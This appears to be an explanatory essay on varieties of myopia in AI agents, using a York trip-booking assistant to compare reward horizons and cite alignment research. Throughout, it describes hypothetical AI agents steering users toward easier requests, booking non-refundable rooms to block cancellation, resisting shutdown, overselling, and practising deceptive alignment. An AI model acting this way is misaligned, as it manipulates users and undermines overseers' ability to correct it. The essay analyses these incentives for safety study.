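# Varieties of myopia in AI agents and what each rules out

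## What does it mean to call an AI agent myopic?

In research on AI safety, a myopic agent is an AI system that disregards some or all of the later consequences of its actions. This is deliberate, because much of the misbehaviour that safety researchers fear involves accepting a worse result now in exchange for a better one later. For example, a system might behave well during testing so that it will be released, or try to change its users so that they will be easier to please next week. A system that gives no weight to those later results has no reason to make such trades.

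An assistant scored on how well it fulfils its user's instructions can raise its score by doing better work or by getting the user to ask for easier things. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post by Xu and Hubinger, gives a similar example, in which an AI whose task is to imitate a human might give the human a simple plan because that makes the human easier to imitate afterwards. They argue that an agent that ignores the future would never do this. Ignoring the future also makes an assistant less useful, since people mostly want assistants that think ahead, and the proposals called myopia differ a good deal in which parts of the future the agent ignores. Comparing them takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores.

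### One session with an assistant

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the learning problem as a loop. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action, and then receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new situation. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In a chat assistant, the policy is the language model, and training adjusts the model so that actions that brought high reward become more likely. Sutton and Barto don't specify the size of a time step. For an assistant, a convenient *step* is one action, such as a message to the user or a call to a search tool.

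Suppose a user planning a weekend in York makes three requests in one sitting: find a morning train, book a hotel near the station, and tell my sister when I arrive. A grader gives the assistant one point each time it completes a request.

| Step | What the assistant does | Instruction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches the timetable | find a train | 0 |
| 2 | asks whether the user minds changing trains | find a train | 0 |
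| 3 | recommends a train | find a train | 1 |
| 4 | searches for hotels | book a hotel | 0 |
| 5 | books a room | book a hotel | 1 |
| 6 | sends the message | tell my sister | 1 |

An *instruction* is one request and all the steps the assistant takes to carry it out, so the first instruction covers steps 1 to 3. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up reward. If the trainers total the points over the whole sitting, the sitting is one episode worth 3 points. They could instead end the episode after each instruction, and the user would notice no difference.

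In the textbook case, each episode begins independently of how the previous one ended, as a new game of chess does. An assistant's users, however, remember earlier episodes and return with expectations that the assistant helped to form. The difference matters because, as Abram Demski observes in *Defining Myopia* (2019), when episodes are truly independent, no strategy that spans them can bring a gain, so a learner has no reason to find one. Myopia is a substantive property only where the agent forgoes a gain that looking further ahead would bring. It is also distinct from forgetfulness, since a myopic assistant can remember every earlier request and use all of them in answering the present one.

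The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards count when training assigns credit to a step. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the credit for step 1 is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

up to the end of the episode. Take the timetable search. With γ = 1 it earns credit for all three points. With γ = 0.5 the point at step 3 counts for a quarter, the point at step 5 for a sixteenth and the point at step 6 for a thirty-second, which makes about 0.34 in all. With γ = 0 only the reward at step 1 itself counts, and that is zero. The search then earns nothing, although the assistant could hardly recommend a train without it.

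A discount rate of zero can mean opposite things in machine learning and economics. Xu and Hubinger define their short-sighted agents as those with "a time discount rate of zero", meaning γ = 0, so the future counts for nothing. Economists use a discount rate to measure how fast value falls with time, and the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University defines the social discount rate in this way. Under that definition, a rate of zero means the future counts in full. The World Bank's *Using a zero-discount rate could help choose better projects* uses the term in this sense and cites the mathematician Frank Ramsey's view that the lives of all generations deserve equal treatment. If ρ is the economist's rate per step, then γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so ρ = 0 gives γ = 1, and γ approaches 0 only as ρ grows without limit. Usage also varies within machine learning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced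 Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls γ a "discount rate" in one place and a "discount factor" in another, of which "discount factor" is the safer term.

### What training rewards and what the agent pursues

An assistant trained at γ = 0 does not necessarily ignore the future. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay that Mikulik adapted from a 2019 talk, explains that selecting a system for a result does not make that result the system's goal. Evolution selected humans for replication, and humans replicate well, yet few of them care about replication as such. If they did, Mikulik remarks, many more would donate sperm and eggs. Mikulik's example from machine learning is an agent rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, where the exit door is always red in training. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects, the agent might walk competently to the red objects because it learned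 to seek red things rather than doors. Nobody could have told these two goals apart in the training mazes.

Reward comes after an action has been chosen, so it plays no part in the choice. Training then uses it to change the policy before the next choice. If the policy aims at anything when it acts, that aim must therefore be something it has learned to represent. Mikulik calls this the agent's *utility*, using the word loosely, without implying that trained systems calculate and maximise. Xu and Hubinger use the term in the same way.

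Myopia can likewise belong to the training or to the agent. *Myopic training* uses a signal that ignores later results, and reinforcement learning with γ = 0 is the standard case. An agent has *myopic cognition* if its own decisions ignore later results. Either can occur without the other. If a grader scores each of the six York steps on its own, a policy with a lasting aim, such as making the user more dependent on it, could earn full marks at every step and still choose the message that serves its aim whenever two are equally good. Conversely, training over whole sessions might reinforce a habit of praising simple itineraries because easier requests tended to follow. A policy with that habit steers its user without forecasting anything, so myopic cognition does not rule out steering if the agent's habits come from training that counted later rewards.

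Xu and Hubinger use "myopia" to refer to a kind of cognition. They think myopic training may produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and they concede that it was unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. They also distinguish how far ahead an agent looks from what it pursues. An agent that considers only the present step could still pursue almost any goal within that step. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic never fully guarantees that it is safe, though they doubt that the extreme cases will matter in practice.

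### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An agent has an *influence incentive* if it can score higher by changing what its user will want or ask for. An agent may have this incentive without acting on it, and Krueger and colleagues define terms for this distinction. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

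Their example is a content recommender that scores points for predicting what its users will click. Some users are harder to predict than others, so the recommender can score higher by driving them away. This incentive exists whichever learning algorithm the engineers choose, but it stays hidden if the algorithm doesn't account for how recommendations affect which users return, because the recommender then won't learn to exploit that effect. Adding a second layer of training, which periodically compares several copies of the recommender and keeps the best performers, may reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which articles drive people away or because another strategy scores higher.

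The same thing could happen in the York session. Suppose that users who are told at step 3 that comparing hotels is a waste of time will accept any room, which makes the second instruction easier. Training with γ = 0 gives the remark at step 3 no credit for the easy point at step 5. This hides the incentive without removing it, so a change in the training procedure can expose it. In the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, γ = 0 did not always hide the incentive.

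Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour either. An assistant with no incentive to change its user's preferences may still change them incidentally, and Krueger and colleagues regard this as often preferable to giving it an incentive to preserve them. People revise their preferences when they hear good arguments and new evidence, and an assistant with an incentive to prevent such changes would have reason to keep those arguments from its user.

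### How to read a causal diagram

Researchers often draw a causal diagram of a situation to determine where an incentive could lie. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Rectangles usually represent *decision nodes*, where an agent, human or artificial, makes a choice. Diamonds represent *utility nodes*, the quantities that matter to an agent. Ovals represent all other facts and events, which nobody in the diagram chooses. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent has that information when choosing.

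Part of the York session, drawn this way, contains the chain

recommendation → user's wishes → second instruction → booking → second reward

and a short arrow from the recommendation straight to the first reward. The recommendation and the booking are the assistant's decisions, the second instruction is the user's decision, and the user's wishes are an oval. To find out whether the assistant could gain by influencing the user's wishes, one looks for a route along the arrows that starts at one of the assistant's decisions, passes through the wishes and ends at a reward that counts for the assistant. If any part of the route is missing, so is the incentive. The diagrams in the paper by Krueger and colleagues work on the same principle: a learner may have an incentive to influence any node that lies downstream of its action. The drawing shows only where influence could pay. Whether it does pay,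 and how much, depends on the numbers.

### Where the term came from

The alignment sense of the word goes back to August 2019. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), looked for properties that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model's workings instead of testing it on every possible input. One candidate was a myopic agent, which considers only "how best to answer the single question that you give to it". Hubinger argued that such an agent would not practise deceptive alignment, in which a system cooperates during training in order to defect later, because it would gain nothing from the later defection. Hubinger did not think myopia was sufficient for safety, but added in the comments that it even makes a system more capable under some training schemes. If a model's task is to predict a human who consults it, a far-sighted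 model might output a blank string, since a human without help is easier to predict.

Demski took up the idea a month later in *Partial Agency*, the first of a sequence of posts, and found at least three names for what seemed to be one phenomenon. Hubinger called it "myopia". The name "stop-gradients" came from a technique in neural-network training that blocks learning through a chosen channel. Demski's own term was "directionality", as when a person changes a map to fit the territory but never changes the territory to fit the map. The map example has no obvious connection with time, and Demski asked whether time preference could cover every case.

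*Defining Myopia* followed in October. In it, Demski proposed specifying how much weight each decision should put on each reward. In "absolute" myopia, each decision puts full weight on its own reward and none on any other; in "episodic" myopia, it puts full weight on all rewards in the same episode. Demski then called an objective myopic in the broad sense if no single set of weights can serve all the decisions. An absolutely myopic assistant in York meets this definition because it gives the point at step 6 full weight at step 6 but none at step 5, when it would give up that point for the smallest immediate gain. Demski recognized that this scheme doesn't address self-fulfilling forecasts, since a forecaster that counts only its present score may still choose, among several possible forecasts, one that will make itself come true. Hubinger wanted a stricter notion, in which the agent's objective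 concerns only its output and not the output's effects. One respondent worried that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by scoring each output according to its expected results.

Another reader complained that the post had left them more confused about myopia. Demski replied five months later that any definition so far was probably too hasty. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) then collected the ways an agent that counts only present reward might still act as if it cared about the future. The word never acquired one agreed definition, and in *Myopia Mythology* (2025) Demski still described it as "a cluster of things which we're trying to form into a research program".

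The kinds of myopia that bear on steering a user differ in which part of the causal diagram they concern. Per-step, per-instruction and per-episode myopia concern the diamonds (rewards), because the agent counts only rewards that fall within the present step, instruction or episode. Zero-discount training credits each action only with its immediate reward, and leaves open what the trained agent will count. *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind method short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", also optimises short-sightedly, but the reward includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step is likely to turn out well. Partial agency concerns the arrows, since the agent may plan far ahead provided it does not optimise through certain channels, such as the user's wishes. Lonely causal decision theory, which *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* presents as a descendant of Hubinger's idea,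 concerns the rectangles (decisions), because the agent treats every other decision, including its own later ones, as unaffected by its present choice.

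## Why would an instruction-following agent try to shape the user's later instructions?

An agent scored on whether it satisfies instructions does better when they are easy, so it has a reason to steer the user toward giving easy ones. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to a "Task AGI", a kind of artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that can do most things people can). *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes this kind of system as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which takes only a bounded amount of effort. Yudkowsky argues that such a system will by default forecast "greater success in the eventualities where it receives easier user instructions". He treats this as one instance of a wider rule that an AGI has a reason to influence people whenever its goal depends on steps that involve them.

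The argument assumes that some instructions are harder to follow than others and that the agent's actions affect which ones it receives. Both are true of almost any assistant. The agent must also have learned how its actions affect the difficulty of later instructions, or its training must have reflected that effect. The premise most open to dispute is that the agent's aim includes following instructions that nobody has given yet.

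If an agent earns points for every instruction it satisfies, the best possible user is one who issues trillions of trivial instructions a second. The agent then has reason to create such a user, or to issue the instructions itself. Developers could prevent it from instructing itself by specifying who may give orders, but it could still press its user for more of them. They could also score the average instruction instead of the total, which would remove the incentive to seek more instructions, but the agent would still gain from easier ones.

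A more promising reply is that an agent devoted to what its user currently wants has no clear reason to manipulate the user, because users don't want to be manipulated. This reply holds if the agent's aim matches the user's wishes exactly. But if training produced only a rough match, the agent may treat the wish not to be manipulated as one consideration among several, and a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

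### This instruction, or whatever instructions come

Developers may well build instruction-following agents. Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, expects instruction-following to be the main safety plan for the first AGIs, with developers reasoning that a system will be safe because it does what they tell it to. Companies already train models to follow instructions, alongside predicting text, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. The plan also seems to make the system *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it or switch it off, because a system that follows instructions would follow an instruction to stop.

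Herd's main worry is that "follow instructions" can mean two different things. Current training rewards a model for fulfilling the last instruction it received. A capable agent that values this instruction above all else has reason to prevent anyone from withdrawing it, since a shutdown or a change of plan would stop it from finishing the job. Herd therefore suggests making the agent value following the next instruction, whatever that turns out to be, and treat the present task as secondary. Such an agent has no reason to protect its present task, but it does have a reason to keep instructions coming, and Herd notes that it might need further orders not to coerce its user into giving them. It also has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it couldn't follow instructions afterward.

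To deal with this, Herd proposes three standing orders, ranked by priority: shut down when told to, stay open to new instructions, and carry out the latest one. Herd admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", but thinks developers might well try it. In the earlier *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd proposed an agent whose goal covers past, present and future instructions together, and conceded that an agent maximising this goal might manipulate its user into scenarios it preferred. Herd suggested questioning the system closely, and rebuilding it if necessary, while it was still too weak to manipulate anyone.

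### Four cases

We can compare these motives by returning to the York trip and assigning illustrative points for how well the response to each instruction satisfies the user. The user first asks for a train. A plain answer recommends the best one and scores 10. The user then asks for a cheap, quiet room near the station with late check-in, a hard request on which the assistant can expect only 4. Alternatively, the assistant could add a paragraph to the train recommendation arguing that comparing hotels is a waste of time. The user finds the digression tiresome and gives the answer 8, but is persuaded, asks for any available room, and gives the booking 10.

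Suppose that each answer takes one step, so that γ is the weight of the second instruction relative to the first. The two courses are then worth

plain: 10 + 4γ

steering: 8 + 10γ

The steering answer scores 2 points less now and 6γ more later, so its total is higher when γ is greater than 1/3. The plain and steering answers total 14 and 18 when γ = 1, and 10.8 and 10 when γ = 0.2. This case is *costly steering*, because the steering answer does worse on the current instruction.

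The assistant can influence the user's later instructions without lowering the score of its first answer. In *free steering*, the assistant makes the same point in a passing phrase that the user doesn't mind, and the first answer still scores 10. In *profitable steering*, the user enjoys hearing that there is no need to bother with hotels, and the first answer scores 11 (the scale goes above 10).

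*Blocking cancellation* concerns a single instruction. The user has asked for a room, and the assistant needs several steps to search and book. If the user calls off the trip before then, which has a probability of 0.3, the instruction scores 0. Searching and booking normally therefore has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The assistant could instead book a non-refundable room at once, which leaves the user nothing to cancel. That room is slightly worse, so it scores 9 rather than 10.

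| Case | Plain: this instruction | Plain: next | Influence: this instruction | Influence: next | Influence wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly steering | 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 | γ > 1/3 |
| Free steering | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | γ > 0 (a tie at γ = 0) |
| Profitable steering | 10 | 4 | 11 | 10 | always |
| Blocking cancellation | 7 (expected) | – | 9 | – | the chance of cancelling exceeds 0.1 |

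In the last row, the agent counts every point within the instruction in full. Its threshold comes from comparing 10(1 − p) with 9, where p is the chance that the user cancels. Even a small chance of cancellation can therefore make blocking worthwhile.

An agent that values following whatever instructions it receives may put effort into steering what the user asks for, while an agent that values following its current instruction may block the user from cancelling it. Fixing one problem can bring back the other. Suppose the trainers award 10 points for obeying a cancellation, so that an assistant that simply does its work scores 10 whether or not the user cancels. The assistant then has no reason to block the cancellation. But a cancellation is about the easiest instruction to follow, so an assistant that expects 4 points for the difficult hotel search would gain 6 by talking the user out of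 the trip.

### When the user's standards change

In the York example the assistant changes what the user asks for, and it also changes the person who does the grading. Standard reinforcement learning has no place for the second effect, since its usual model, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this model to let the reward function change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* consists of

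⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S is the set of states of the outside world and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of possible states of the user, and each θ in it includes whatever affects the user's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a user in state θ would give to the action and its result, so two versions of the same user can score the same event differently. In York, θ might be "particular about hotels" or "content with any room", and the steering answer moves the user from the first to the second.

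The model leaves open whose scores the agent should maximise. One natural choice is the *real-time reward* objective, which lets the user judge each step as they are at that step:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over all steps t.

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this because each click comes from the user as they are at the time. An assistant that collects a rating after every instruction would be similar.

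Their main example shows how the objective can go wrong. At each step, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10, but one exposure makes him a believer who rates further theories at +100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone scores 30, while showing him theories each time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The real-time objective therefore favours converting him, although he objects at the start. This is another case of costly steering, with larger numbers. Over two steps the objective does not favour converting him, and the length of the agent's horizon also affects such incentives in other ways.

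A defender of the objective could reply that Bob really is better off if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the scores assumes that they accumulate over time and that Bob's points before and after his conversion measure the same thing, and both assumptions are contested. The total of 18 in costly steering depends on the same assumptions. It combines 8 points from a user with high standards and 10 from a user who has learned to expect little, and the second user may simply award points more easily.

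### What counts as influence

Any answer changes a user somewhat, so a definition of influence needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an *inactive policy*, written π_noop, which always does nothing. If ξ^θ is the sequence of states that the user passes through, then P(ξ^θ | π_noop) describes how the user would have developed without the system. A policy π influences the user if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

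An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user in this sense.

Under the definition, an incentive exists only if every optimal policy steers, and this condition affects the result in free steering. This example assumes that the plain answer leaves the user's standards as they would have been without the assistant. With any γ above zero, every optimal policy steers, so there is an incentive. At γ = 0 the two answers tie, so a policy that doesn't steer is also optimal and there is no incentive under the definition. An agent that breaks the tie at random could still steer.

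The definition is deliberately broad enough to include side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards only random behaviour. If acting at random happens to change the user, the objective creates an incentive for influence under this definition, even though the agent gets no reward for the change.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a narrower concept, the *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it could change its score by affecting that variable separately from the other effects of its action. In costly steering, the steering answer loses 2 points directly and gains 6γ through the user's changed wishes, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over those wishes whenever γ is above zero. The random agent has no such incentive. The narrower concept identifies what an agent could use as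 a means to a higher score. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader one, which describes what successful training would do to people, because side effects can also do harm. They concede that it is hard to say in practice what "doing nothing" would mean for a given system.

### Removing the incentive is not forbidding the change

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the incentive to exploit *delicate* state, a part of the world that is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. It does this by scoring an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

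In the York example, this means valuing the second instruction as though the first answer had not changed the user's wishes, so it is worth 4 either way. With γ = 1, costly steering now totals 12 and the plain answer 14, so the assistant has no incentive to steer. Free steering ties with the plain answer at 14. Profitable steering still comes out ahead, 15 to 14, because the user likes the steering answer itself. In that case the assistant still changes the user's mind about hotels, although it no longer gains anything from the change.

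A toy experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how such an agent treats the part of the world it may not exploit. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent that plans as if the person's position were fixed takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short route, because nothing in its objective requires it to ignore what has happened.

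A stronger measure is to forbid change. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule under which the agent may maximise real-time reward only with policies that leave the user's development exactly as it would have been under inaction. This rules out all three kinds of steering, including the profitable one. It also rules out most of what an assistant is for, and in most of their examples the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Even asking a question can break the rule, because people often form preferences while answering, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) recount in *Constructive Alignment*. In a classic experiment, people looked more favourably on a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the two figures were equivalent. An assistant that asks whether the user minds changing trains may help to create the preference it is asking about.

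Rewarding the agent for keeping the user unchanged is also different from forbidding it to influence the user. If the user's sister is about to call and recommend a particular hotel, an assistant rewarded this way has a reason to block the call. An assistant under the rule against influence would have to let the call have whatever effect it would have had anyway.

That motive can arise without anyone intending it. A designer might try to discourage steering by scoring everything according to the user's initial standards. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, this objective rewards showing him more of them, and winning him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Scoring by initial standards can also change people. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant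 that serves this ambition pushes him into a life of poetry, and he comes to hate it.

Of the three measures, removing the incentive leaves the most room for ordinary help, but it is safe only if the side effects it permits are safe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require *stability*, which means that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut under any amount of random fumbling. Political beliefs might be stable, since people already hear arguments from many directions. But stability is hard to prove, and in their simulated recommender even random recommendations shifted users' tastes.

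### Influence that people want

Some assistants are meant to change their users. A tutor fails if it leaves a pupil's interests and beliefs unchanged, as does a therapy chatbot that never alters how a patient thinks. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions shape preferences openly and deliberately, as when schools encourage tolerance or health services try to make smoking less attractive. They would judge influence by how people's values develop under it, including whether people endorse the result on reflection and whether it rests on good information.

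Scores alone may not separate influence that people would want from influence they wouldn't. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa with her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and once energised she rates nudges at +100. The states, actions and scores are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

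Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require deciding which version of a person is right. It permits influence only if every version of the user that the system could bring about rates the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. A lesson would pass if the pupil values it both before and after learning it. But for Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes, so the test protects Bob but also prevents a personal trainer from ever suggesting exercise.

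## Which later instructions count for an agent that looks ahead one step, one instruction or one episode?

Developers can weaken the incentive to steer without first deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. They can limit which rewards the agent counts, and Demski's weights give an exact way to write such a limit down. Let rᵢ be the reward at step i, and let fₙ(i) be the weight that the decision at step n puts on it. At step n, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

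Vₙ = Σ fₙ(i) rᵢ, summed over all steps i.

A step here is one message or tool call. Each horizon is a rule for filling in the weights:

- Per-step myopia: fₙ(i) = 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise.
- Per-instruction myopia: fₙ(i) = 1 if steps i and n belong to the same instruction, and 0 otherwise.
- Per-episode myopia: fₙ(i) = 1 if steps i and n belong to the same episode, and 0 otherwise.
- Exponential discounting: fₙ(i) = γ^(i−n) for every step i from n onwards.

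Weights on rewards before step n make no difference, because the agent can no longer change those rewards. In the York session, the hotel search at step 4 earns nothing itself, while the booking at step 5 and the message to the sister at step 6 earn a point each. The search has the following value under each of the four rules.

| Agent at step 4 | Weight on step 4 | Weight on step 5 | Weight on step 6 | Total |
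|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-instruction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Per-episode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The per-episode agent counts the point for the message even though the search doesn't help earn it. If some way of searching for hotels made the message easier to send, this agent, unlike the per-instruction agent, would have a reason to search that way.

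### Plans that change with time

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if it will later want to abandon the plan it prefers now. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a human example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + κd), produces this reversal. With κ = 0.2, the $110 is initially worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3, so the person prefers the $110. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 91.7 and the $100 is worth 100, so the person prefers the $100.

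Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment if and only if the weights it uses at any later time are a rescaled copy of its starting weights, for all the rewards still to come. Rescaling is allowed because doubling every weight, for example, leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Exponential discounting meets this condition, since γ^(i−n) is γ^i multiplied by the same factor for every reward. Per-step myopia fails it, because the weight on each later reward changes from 0 to 1 when its step arrives, and no multiple of 0 is 1. Per-instruction myopia meets the condition until the instruction ends and then fails it, and per-episode myopia does the same at the end of an episode.

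It also matters whether a horizon has a fixed end or moves with the agent. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that always counts only the present step and the next one prefers to wait a step for 2/3, then another for 3/4, and so waits forever and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step. An assistant with a moving two-step horizon could likewise keep putting off booking a hotel because it always expects the next search to find a slightly better room. A per-instruction assistant with a deadline would not, because the deadline doesn't move. Without a deadline or any penalty for delay, even that assistant has no best plan, since booking later is always better.

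A myopic assistant is designed to be somewhat inconsistent. When it chooses a train, it is supposed to ignore the hotel score, although it will optimize for that score a few minutes later. This makes it less useful when instructions depend on each other. If the best train reaches York after the hotel reception closes, a per-instruction assistant that hasn't been told about the hotel will still recommend that train, even if it could predict the hotel request. The user can prevent this by mentioning the hotel in the first request, which makes the arrival time part of the current instruction.

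Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent may give up some reward to commit itself in advance if it expects to become short-sighted. A per-step agent has no reason to do this, because it gives no weight to rewards from its later decisions.

### Steering and blocking at each horizon

In costly steering, each answer takes a single step, so the per-step and per-instruction agents both choose the plain answer, which earns 10 points, over the steering answer, which earns 8. A per-episode agent does the same if the trainers end the episode after each instruction. If both instructions fall in one episode, it steers, because steering earns 18 points in total and answering plainly earns 14. The trainers can therefore create or remove the incentive to steer by moving the episode boundary, without changing anything the user sees.

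The per-instruction agent can have a reason to block cancellation when the per-step agent has none. Suppose the grader scores the room only at the last step of the instruction, once the booking is final. The assistant's first move is either to start an ordinary search, with an expected final score of 7, or to book a non-refundable room, which blocks cancellation and has a final score of 9. The per-instruction agent counts the final score, so it books the non-refundable room. For the per-step agent, both moves earn 0, so it has no reason to prefer either, and it would choose the search if booking the room lowered its score at that step by even a fraction of a point.

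| Agent | Plain answer | Steering answer | Ordinary search | Non-refundable room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-instruction | 10 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Per-episode, one instruction per episode | 10 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Per-episode, both instructions in one episode | 14 | 18 | 7 | 9 |

A drawback of per-step myopia is that the two zeros also leave the agent with no reason to search for a hotel. The protection also depends on when the points arrive, because even the shortest horizon doesn't remove influence that earns points immediately. If the grader awarded them at booking, the per-step agent would book the non-refundable room immediately, because a search earns nothing at that step.

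Lengthening the horizon can remove the incentive to block, so an agent that looks further ahead is not always more dangerous. Suppose a user who cancels the trip makes another request in the same episode, worth x points. Working normally is then worth 7 + 0.3x to a per-episode agent, which exceeds the 9 points from blocking when x is more than about 6.7. The per-instruction agent ignores the replacement request and still blocks.

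### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons reduce unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects of horizon length, which can occur in any combination.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes five messages to change someone's mind, an agent trained over four-message episodes can't do it during training, so training can't reward it. Shortening the horizon rules out slow methods of persuasion but not quick ones.

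With a longer horizon, an agent can also gain more from influencing a user than it loses. Over H steps, a recommender that keeps showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 100H − 200, against 10H for leaving him alone, so converting him scores higher over three steps but not over two. In an endless episode with exponential discounting, converting him scores higher when γ exceeds 0.55. A per-step recommender would never convert Bob, but if he already believed the theories for some other reason, it would keep showing them to him because it would score 100 points each time.

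Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for real-time reward. Their theorem covers a user who has two possible sets of standards and moves from the first to the second only if the agent takes a particular action. The change is permanent, and the model is deterministic. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. The agent loses score only once in bringing about the change, while the advantage recurs at every later step and eventually outweighs that loss.

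Suppose that in York, persuading the user to accept any room raises the score of every later hotel request from 4 to 10. If the agent loses 2 points by persuading the user, it recovers them at the next request, but if it loses 60, it needs ten requests to recover them. So a large loss from steering protects the user only if the agent's horizon is short enough. The theorem does not cover every case of influence, and even Bob falls outside its conditions because he returns to his original views when left alone.

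The third effect favours long horizons, because an agent that looks further ahead can take account of the harm its influence does later. Clickbait earns a recommender more engagement now but makes users trust its recommendations less afterwards. A recommender that counts only the present click always chooses clickbait, while one that looks far enough ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Similarly, suppose that when an assistant oversells a hotel, the user's delight raises the score for the booking from 10 to 11, but disappointment on arrival lowers the next score from 10 to 6. A per-instruction agent oversells the hotel, while a per-episode agent that counts both scores describes it honestly, because honesty earns a total of 20 and overselling earns 17.

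This correction works only if the harm shows up in the reward. A user whose standards have fallen may keep giving high scores for as long as scores are counted, in which case a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

### Where an instruction ends

Per-instruction myopia needs a rule for deciding which steps belong to the same instruction. Some instructions, unlike those in the York session, run for months. If a user says "keep my travel spending under £200 a month", that instruction still applies when the user later asks for a trip, so each request affects its score. A per-instruction assistant then has a reason to talk the user out of travelling. It does not value the later requests for themselves, but influencing them helps it satisfy an instruction it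 already has. Treating each month as a separate instruction would shorten the horizon, but the assistant would still gain by discouraging a trip in the current month.

Clarifying questions raise the same difficulty within a few minutes. Suppose the assistant asks neutrally whether the user minds changing trains, learns that they want a direct one, and can expect a score of 7. If it instead asks "Changing once is fine, isn't it?", the user agrees and the expected score is 9. A per-instruction assistant prefers the leading question if the question and the answer belong to one instruction. The developers could rule that each reply from the user begins a new instruction. The assistant would then have no reason to shape the answer, but it would also have no reason to ask, because the points come after the reply, so it would guess instead.

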